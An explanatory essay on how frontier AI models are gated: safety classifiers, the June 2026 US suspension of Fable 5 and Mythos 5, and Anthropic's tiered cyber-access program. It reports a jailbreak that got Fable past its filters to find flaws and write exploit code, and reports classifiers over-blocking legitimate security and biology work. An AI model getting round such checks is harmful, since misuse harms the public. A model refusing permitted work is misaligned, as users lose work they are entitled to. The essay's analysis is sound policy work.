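Anthropic set the filters strictly so that it could release Fable sooner, and said they would block some harmless requests. In its early data, the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average hides large differences between users. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and triggered the filters every time, the average could still be below 5%. The figure also does not show what share of the blocked requests were harmless.

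The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that triggered a handover was sometimes comically broad, though he still considered Fable the best model available. Outsiders can measure how often the filters block harmless questions by sending some and counting the blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, did this with multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. But Anthropic can change the filters at any time without changing the model, so such a measurement may soon be out of date.

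Later versions blocked less. Axios reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions. Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the two biology figures measure the same thing, then of every 100 blocks in June, 9 remained:

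100 × (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.40) = 9

Reports disagree on what fell by 55%. Help Net Security says it was all blocks, while *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) says it was wrongful blocks. The difference matters because a filter can also block less by missing more attacks. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared had not prevented any harm.

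Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Organizations that want to do such work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Companies with an enterprise subscription can also use Mythos 5.2 without approval, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This helps some organizations that the closed list left out, because Anthropic limits what they can do with the model instead of vetting them.

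Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, but blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic presumably kept the older model because its successors are too good at hacking. In a test using previously published flaws, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards off, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. As Fable improves and the cybersecurity fallback stays the same, users whose requests are wrongly blocked face a bigger drop in capability.

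### What the classifiers have to get right

Under Project Glasswing, an outsider had to gain access to the model before misusing it. Every Fable customer already has access, and an attacker who gets past the filters can use the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic can no longer rely on choosing its users carefully, so it depends almost entirely on the filters and the monitoring behind them to prevent misuse.

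Anthropic made that work easier by having the filters detect whether a request involves exploit writing or biology research, regardless of the user's intent. Because this blocks defenders as well as attackers, defenders have to prove who they are to get the full model. The design therefore depends on a good approval process for legitimate users as well as on accurate filters.

Filtering also depends on Anthropic knowing which subjects are dangerous, because Fable answers at full strength on anything the filters do not cover. Mythos Preview's hacking skill appeared without specific training, and a later model could become dangerous in another field in the same way. If Anthropic's own tests missed this before release, customers might discover it.

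The filters also offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights. The system card says a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. In June, Anthropic did not believe any state was making this a priority.

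## June 2026: the US government decides who gets access

Anthropic picked its own Glasswing partners, and OpenAI wrote its own rules for Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 the US government began to make some of these decisions itself. In two weeks it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, let selected American organizations use one of those models again, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers.

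### An order for voluntary review

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

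The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first group of partners had included few such organizations.

The order did not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a model. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new law. But the Commerce Department could already control exports, and it used that power ten days later.

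### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners. On June 12, the government used them to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company took both models offline for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

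The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, who had found a way past Fable's filters. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reported that the finding made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

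On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic relied mainly on knowing its users for Mythos 5, which the Amazon report did not affect, but for Fable it relied on the filters that the researchers had gotten past.

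Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the terms of Fable's return. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to notify it of serious jailbreaks. It also offered computing power for government tests.

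Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of June 30 removed the export license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But by then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations, and was still coordinating with the government about other organizations.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

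OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol before launching it. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released the model to about 20 customers instead of the public. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved them, and Quartz (2026) calls the group a government-curated list.

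CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. After the administration approved a broad release, OpenAI began offering the model to the public on July 9, Quartz reported.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
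| June 12 | Offline | Offline | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Offline | Selected US organizations | About 20 customers |
| July 1 | Public | Selected US organizations | About 20 customers |
| July 9 | Public | Selected US organizations | Public |

### Nationality as a criterion

A nationality rule is meant to keep technology away from foreign governments and people who might work for them. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the same American office. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it explains why the ban applied to Anthropic's own staff.

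An employer can apply such a rule to a few hundred engineers by checking their documents once. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address suggests where someone is, but not their nationality. Business customers would have had to check their own employees, and perhaps the users of their products. The methods used to predict age would not work here, because the way people use a chatbot reveals little about their citizenship.

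Nationality also doesn't indicate a user's purpose or how well they protect their account. The check excludes a hospital's security team in Germany but admits an American criminal. A foreign intelligence service could get around it by using an American front company or taking over an American's account.

An example with invented numbers shows how blunt the criterion is for a public service. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 70 million are foreign nationals. Of the 10,000 malicious users, 8,000 are foreign. A perfect nationality check would stop those 8,000, but it would also turn away many legitimate users:

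70,000,000 − 8,000 = 69,992,000 legitimate users turned away
69,992,000 / 8,000 ≈ 8,749 for each malicious user stopped

The nationality check is only slightly more selective than shutting the service down for everyone, which would turn away 9,999 legitimate users for each malicious one. The screening scheme in the example at the start turned away about 22 legitimate users for each malicious one.

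By this calculation, the harm from one attacker would have to be nearly 9,000 times the benefit to one legitimate user. A hostile state's hackers might well do that much damage, which is the best argument for the rule. Banning only particular countries or organizations would exclude far fewer harmless people, but attackers might evade that ban more easily by using someone else's identity.

Access outside the United States remained a problem after June. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the US had Mythos 5.1. News reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest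 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Keeping such testers out harms safety, since the institute had found a new jailbreak for Fable within hours.

### The dispute over the restrictions

The administration had some reason for alarm. Three weeks before the ban, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Then Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Mythos Preview's successor. Officials who could not tell how serious the finding was might reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts examined it. Sacks said Amodei had told Washington in April that he had created a "cyber weapon," and that there was "some truth to it."

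Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of its own model as a short-term step, but argued that making such limits routine would keep the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and foreign partners. Both companies stood to lose money from delays, but their objections could still be valid.

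Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." According to Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, at least 100 executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the government with concerns. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary order had become an involuntary system of advance approval.

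Anthropic's relations with the administration make the concern about process more pressing. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This doesn't show that the ban was retaliation, but without published criteria, outsiders have little basis for ruling that out.

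### Whether rival models make restriction pointless

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

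Anthropic's tests support him. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. The behavior in the Amazon report therefore added almost no marginal risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's measure.

But the government may have worried that a better jailbreak would get past Fable's filters and give users the full abilities of Mythos 5. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 had succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

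That gap was closing quickly. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. Sol found flaws and building blocks for attacks in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It had safeguards, so an attacker whom Anthropic had shut out could not simply switch to it. Restricting a model becomes pointless once an equally capable one is available with weak safeguards or downloadable weights.

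A simple model shows how the size and length of the gap matter. Let H be the harm per day that a public release would add if no rival existed, B the benefit per day that users lose under a restriction, and T the number of days until rivals catch up. If the gap closes at a steady rate, a restriction prevents H(1 − t/T) of harm on day t. It is worth keeping while:

H(1 − t/T) > B
t < T(1 − B/H)

If H is three times B, the restriction is worthwhile for about 53 days when rivals catch up in 80 days, and for 120 days when they take 180 days. If H is smaller than B, the restriction is never worthwhile.

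For an unfiltered Mythos 5, H could be very large. For Fable, H includes only the harm that gets past the filters, while B includes the loss to everyone who used it for ordinary work. Stamos's argument is therefore much stronger for Fable than for Mythos 5. The ban also kept Mythos 5 from defenders for two weeks while they had a backlog of flaws to repair, so it wasted some of the time a restriction is supposed to give them.

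Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models; how many kinds of attack it helps with; how easily someone can turn it into a real attack; and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on at least the first.

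Critics also feared that the restrictions would help foreign competitors. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow US innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Stamos said the ban was about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted to beat China. The State Department told Combs that protecting critical technology was compatible with American dominance. An interruption of less than three weeks probably did little lasting damage to Anthropic's sales, but foreign businesses that lost Fable overnight have a good reason to keep a second supplier.

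### Review since June

The administration finalized its review framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, companies must limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. It was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

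The framework excludes open models, so restricting closed ones will achieve less as open ones catch up.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only big companies have read the rules. Keeping the hacking tests classified is easier to defend because the details could help attackers, but that reason hardly applies to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

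The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only." Companies have generally cooperated. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and federal officials review access to the highest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

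### Who would approve a release

Three proposals in Congress would give the government's role a basis in law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalize the current practice. A power to block alone lets a developer release a model unless the government acts. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

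Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Amazon report would almost certainly not have met that standard. The drawback is that convincing evidence of such a risk may appear only after many people already have the model.

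Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP expects them to struggle to pass a law because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan may also have to proceed without her Republican co-author.

The power to approve models does not by itself determine who chooses the first customers. A regulator that can delay a release could negotiate over the customer list, much as the administration did with GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the law limits what officials can ask for in return for approval.

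## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: published criteria for three tiers

Anthropic has published detailed criteria for its cybersecurity customers, while the US government has not said publicly how it chooses trusted partners for new models. Anthropic's applicants can therefore see in advance which documents they need, and outsiders can judge whether those documents are sufficient proof.

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. It was for security professionals who kept having legitimate work blocked by the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing and created three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anyone can still use the public models to review code, repair known flaws, look for flaws in their own source code and sort security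 alerts, but the safeguards block most other security work.

All three tiers cover the same models, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. They differ in how many cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic removes. Its safeguards for biology and other fields stay on.

### What each tier allows

The rules are on a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In early December 2026 they were as follows.

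| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive | Organizations that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
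| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of competence and other documents, depending on the applicant | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, API keys replaced at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
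| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An API key is a code that a program uses in place of a password, and anyone who copies one can use the account until the key expires. From December 15, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and ban long-lived keys.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Red Team customers still face automatic blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

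Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, to measure how much each tier unlocks. Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each of 10 challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

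That is 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. Red Team Access therefore relies on vetting and monitoring customers to prevent attacks like these. A stolen Defense account would be much less useful to an attacker, though how much less is uncertain. Even if every attempt were independent, 4 successes in 50 would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The test also includes only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt Defense customers' legitimate work.

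The user limits reduce the number of accounts an attacker could take over. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, independently of the others:

25 users: 1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22% chance of at least one takeover
75 users: 1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53%
500 users: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

A cap of 75 users is not much protection by itself, which is a good reason to combine the caps with strict login rules. If better login security cut the risk per user to 0.1%, the combined risk for 75 users would fall to about 7%, lower than for 25 users with ordinary logins.

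An API customer assigns the program to workspaces, which are separate areas of its account with their own users. Every administrator counts toward the organization's cap. If the organization exceeds the cap, every workspace loses the program's access until the number is back within it.

### What the documents prove

Identity is the easiest thing to establish. An individual needs a physical passport, driver's license or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

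For Red Team Access, the other documents depend on the kind of applicant.

- **An in-house team** must prove that its organization has a security program, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report flaws. The organization also names the testing team and its leader, states its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it needs one sign of skill: professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
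- **A government team** needs the same, apart from proof of the security program.
- **A testing firm** needs only one recognized credential in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, the right to assign numbers in the public CVE catalog of software flaws, or a recent credit there for finding a flaw.
- **A smaller testing firm** without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted document from a job.

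Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, though Anthropic accepts an applicant's own website for some items.

| Evidence | What it should establish | How far Anthropic can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, selfie, business registration | Identity | Well, through the document check and public registers |
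| Certification, accreditation, CVE credit | Competence | Well, through the issuer or a public list |
| Redacted report or statement of work | Competence, and usually a past client's permission | Partly, because the redactions may hide the client |
| Confirmation that someone approves each test | Authority over the systems | Hardly; the applicant attests to it |
| Login rules, managed devices, background checks | Ability to keep the access from leaking | Mostly by attestation |

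Software can enforce a few of the attested controls. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a program works only in workspaces that meet its requirements, and the console flags any missing requirements. The console can therefore detect a long-lived API key, but it can't verify that an employer ran a background check.

The evidence is weakest on whether a tester has the system owner's permission, which separates a penetration test from a break-in. Anthropic could ask for that permission in writing before each test, but it would then have the same problem OpenAI had when it reviewed GPT-3 applications by hand. If one customer had 75 testers who each started a new test every week, Anthropic would have to read 3,900 permissions a year from that customer alone.

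The competence documents help here because a public record takes time to build and its owner could lose it by misusing the model, although a skilled tester can still attack someone without permission. The one-year rule likewise stops criminals who registered a company recently, but not those who planned ahead.

### When the customer has customers

Approval normally covers internal use, meaning security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. External use, which is work for the organization's customers or a product they use, needs a separate approval for each service or product.

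Anthropic divides external use by how much access the end customer has to the model. In a managed service, the approved company's own staff use Claude on the customer's systems. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a list of flaws or repaired code, and never sees the model's raw output. In a constrained product, customers operate a tool themselves but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner with a start button could be one example. An unconstrained product is anything else the customer uses directly, including a chat window.

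Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and aims to decide in about a week. In early October it was only collecting expressions of interest in products, according to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It has since opened constrained products to applications, but only with Defense Access and with data retention on. It does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products.

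A chat window is the hardest case because Anthropic has vetted only the seller. The people typing have shown no ID, certification or permission to test anything, so the limits on users would mean very little. OpenAI faces the same problem when people use its models through another company. In a managed service, a trained employee reads every request and can ask who owns the system. A constrained product has no such employee, but its developer has decided in advance what the tool can do. Someone could still point a scanner at another company's website, so the seller would need to check for itself who owns the target.

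These rules affect how quickly the models reach organizations that will never apply for access themselves. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would soon be available in partners' defense tools.

### Three invented applicants

**A lone bug hunter** looks for flaws in companies' products and collects bounties. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, her passport, a description of her work and, ideally, public links to flaws she has reported. Although the products belong to other people, Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need a second approval.

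With Defense Access, she can analyze a flaw and confirm that it is real, but her tier doesn't allow a full penetration test, regardless of her skill. If she registered a company, it could apply for Red Team Access once it had a CVE credit in its own name. Without such a credential, she would have to hire a second certified tester and wait a year.

A two-person testing firm that is eight months old is too young for the small-firm route, even if both partners hold certifications and have satisfied clients. It can still get Defense Access while it waits four months for its first anniversary. It could qualify sooner by finding a flaw in widely used software and having the firm, not just one partner, credited in the CVE catalog, because the rules set no minimum age for firms with such a credential. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

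Because the firm tests other companies' systems, it also needs approval for a managed service, and it can apply for that only after joining the program. By Anthropic's targets, the two reviews would take about three weeks for Red Team Access. With Defense Access, the firm could offer clients defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software, after about nine days.

Defense Access is the right tier for a power company's security team because most of its staff watch for intruders and repair flaws. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organization for a higher tier.

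If the company also has a team that attacks its own office network, that team can apply for Red Team Access. It would have to provide the documents required of an in-house team and the company's listing in its sector's registry. If the company hires an outside firm for such tests, the firm has to apply. Specialized Access would make sense only for a few people who are authorized to attack the systems that control the grid and can show what Red Team Access keeps them from doing. Anthropic would review that application with the US government.

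A higher tier would not help the company much if, like the water utility mentioned earlier, it has nobody who can run the model safely. Two days after the October expansion, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It offers models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to those who protect the control systems of power, water and transport.

### Blocked work and slow approvals

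Practitioners the program is meant to help have described their experiences with it. These are individual accounts, and most date from before October, when there was one level of access.

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, triggered the safeguards in April after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings in the version control program git. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes the safeguards interrupting a September session in which he intended no offensive work. He thinks this happened because the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. He still supports the restriction and would have worried more without one.

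To apply, Van de Meer submitted a photo ID, completed a questionnaire and gave his blog and online profiles as public evidence of his work. Decisions could be quick in those months. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block in the morning and approval by the afternoon. But in the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer who used Claude through the programming app Cursor reported that Anthropic referred such users to Cursor, which had no option to apply. Anthropic now accepts applications through other companies' platforms for its two lower tiers, if the platform supports them.

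The angriest account is techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026). The author, a product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they controlled. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The author objected to having to wait several days, hand over an ID and give up any exemption from data retention to get permission to protect their own service, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU.

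KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy allows people to test systems they own, but the filter can't determine who owns the project. KIberblick adds that the author did not say which Claude model was involved.

Techtipsy also makes the familiar argument that criminals use models without safeguards. The argument is good for this task, which a freely available model could do, but less persuasive for the multi-stage attacks in Anthropic's test, where an open model may not be an adequate substitute. The public version should let people find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic says it already does, but the classifiers do not always recognize this work.

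As with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, a security team needs approval before an attack begins, because even a two-day review is slow for a company with an intruder in its network. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, so if each review of a Defense application takes two days, the whole process takes at least 11. An organization that applies for a higher tier gets the lower one during the review, if it qualifies.

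After approval, an administrator may still have to turn on access, and approval for one account does not carry over to another. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. In its approval email under the old scheme, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told users to check that they were in the right account and that the work wasn't prohibited, then report a suspected false positive through a form. These reports help Anthropic improve the filter, but a tester with a deadline may have to finish the work with another tool.

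### Small firms, foreign firms and Anthropic's discretion

The requirements for Red Team Access are easier to meet for organizations that already have the documents. A large bank has an annual report and probably a security certificate, while a young firm would have to pay for certifications and audits. Firms outside Britain and the United States may find some of the options useless, because CHECK is a British government scheme and FedRAMP is an American one. The CVE credit is the fairest option, since it depends on finding a flaw rather than on a firm's size or country.

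For companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, KIberblick considers data retention the most delicate condition. Because the records may describe unrepaired flaws in a company's own product, KIberblick recommends involving the people responsible for data protection and security before applying. It also advises companies to apply as organizations rather than rely on one employee's ID. Before October, Anthropic suggested that API customers with zero data retention open a separate workspace with retention on, which keeps the rest of their work out of the records.

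Foreign organizations also face less predictable decisions. In its early October rules, Anthropic listed five things that could count against an applicant:

- its main business is not defense;
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is and what it does;
- its legal environment creates a risk that someone could divert the access or compel the company to share it;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers;
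- it does not meet the higher requirements of the tier it wants.

It is reasonable to consider a company's legal environment, because even an honest company may be unable to refuse its own government. But Anthropic named no countries, so a firm could not tell in advance whether the rule applied to it. The list no longer appears in the December version, which makes such a rejection even harder to predict. For Specialized Access, the US government also takes part in the review, and applicants have no published standard for how it judges them.

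Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion," if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to be able to act quickly, since someone with a stolen Red Team account could do a lot of damage in a few hours. But penetration testing looks like an attack, so monitoring will sometimes flag honest customers. The rules provide for neither a warning nor an appeal to anyone outside the company. The two-person firm could lose a client if it were mistakenly suspended in the middle of a contract. A quick suspension followed by an independent review within a few days would protect such customers without leaving a dangerous account open.

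### Figures on benefits and misuse

Anthropic has published much more about the flaws its models find than about who uses the models. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some of the partners.

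The survey figures come from 33 reports that used different categories for their findings, according to ETV Bharat. On average, each report would account for about 3,900 of the partners' flaws, so a few large software companies could easily dominate the total. The figures are evidence that the models help carefully chosen partners, most of whom joined before Anthropic wrote the October criteria. A lone researcher or small testing firm may get quite different results.

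Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people and organizations have applied to the program, how many it turned away, or how often approved customers misused their access. The number of Red Team accounts it has closed would be particularly useful, because that tier's safeguards stopped none of the attacks in Anthropic's own test.

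## Biology research: access through institutions

Biologists who want the strongest models for their field generally have to get access through an institution. OpenAI and Anthropic vet the company, university laboratory or public agency, and rely on it to supervise its own staff. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a bug hunter working alone can apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with a passport and a description of her work.

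### Why biology is treated differently

A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine against a disease that has started to spread takes months at best to develop, test and produce, and then has to reach people one at a time. Better tools still help defenders, but a head start doesn't remove the danger the way fixing a software flaw does.

Biology, like computer security, has a dual-use problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs.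 Experts in such a program would know how to disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research.

The scale of the possible harm changes what screening has to achieve. Imagine a company that vets customers so well that it admits only one malicious user for every 20,000 legitimate ones, each of whom gains $1,000 from the model. Access is worth granting if the expected harm from the malicious user is below $20 million. Let H be the damage from a successful attack, and p the chance that the model turns this user's failure into a success:

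p × H < $20 million

Computer attack, H = $100 million: p < 1 in 5
Engineered outbreak, H = $1 trillion: p < 1 in 50,000

The figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases is realistic. A company could plausibly estimate whether a model helps one attacker in five. No experiment can measure a chance of 1 in 50,000, so a company can't establish that access is safe through good vetting alone. This is a reason to keep blocking help with weapons even for approved biologists.

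Laboratories are already supervised, unlike most security researchers. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require institutions that receive its money for research with engineered DNA to have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution. In the United States, people who handle the most dangerous pathogens must also pass an FBI security check, which an AI company could hardly run itself.

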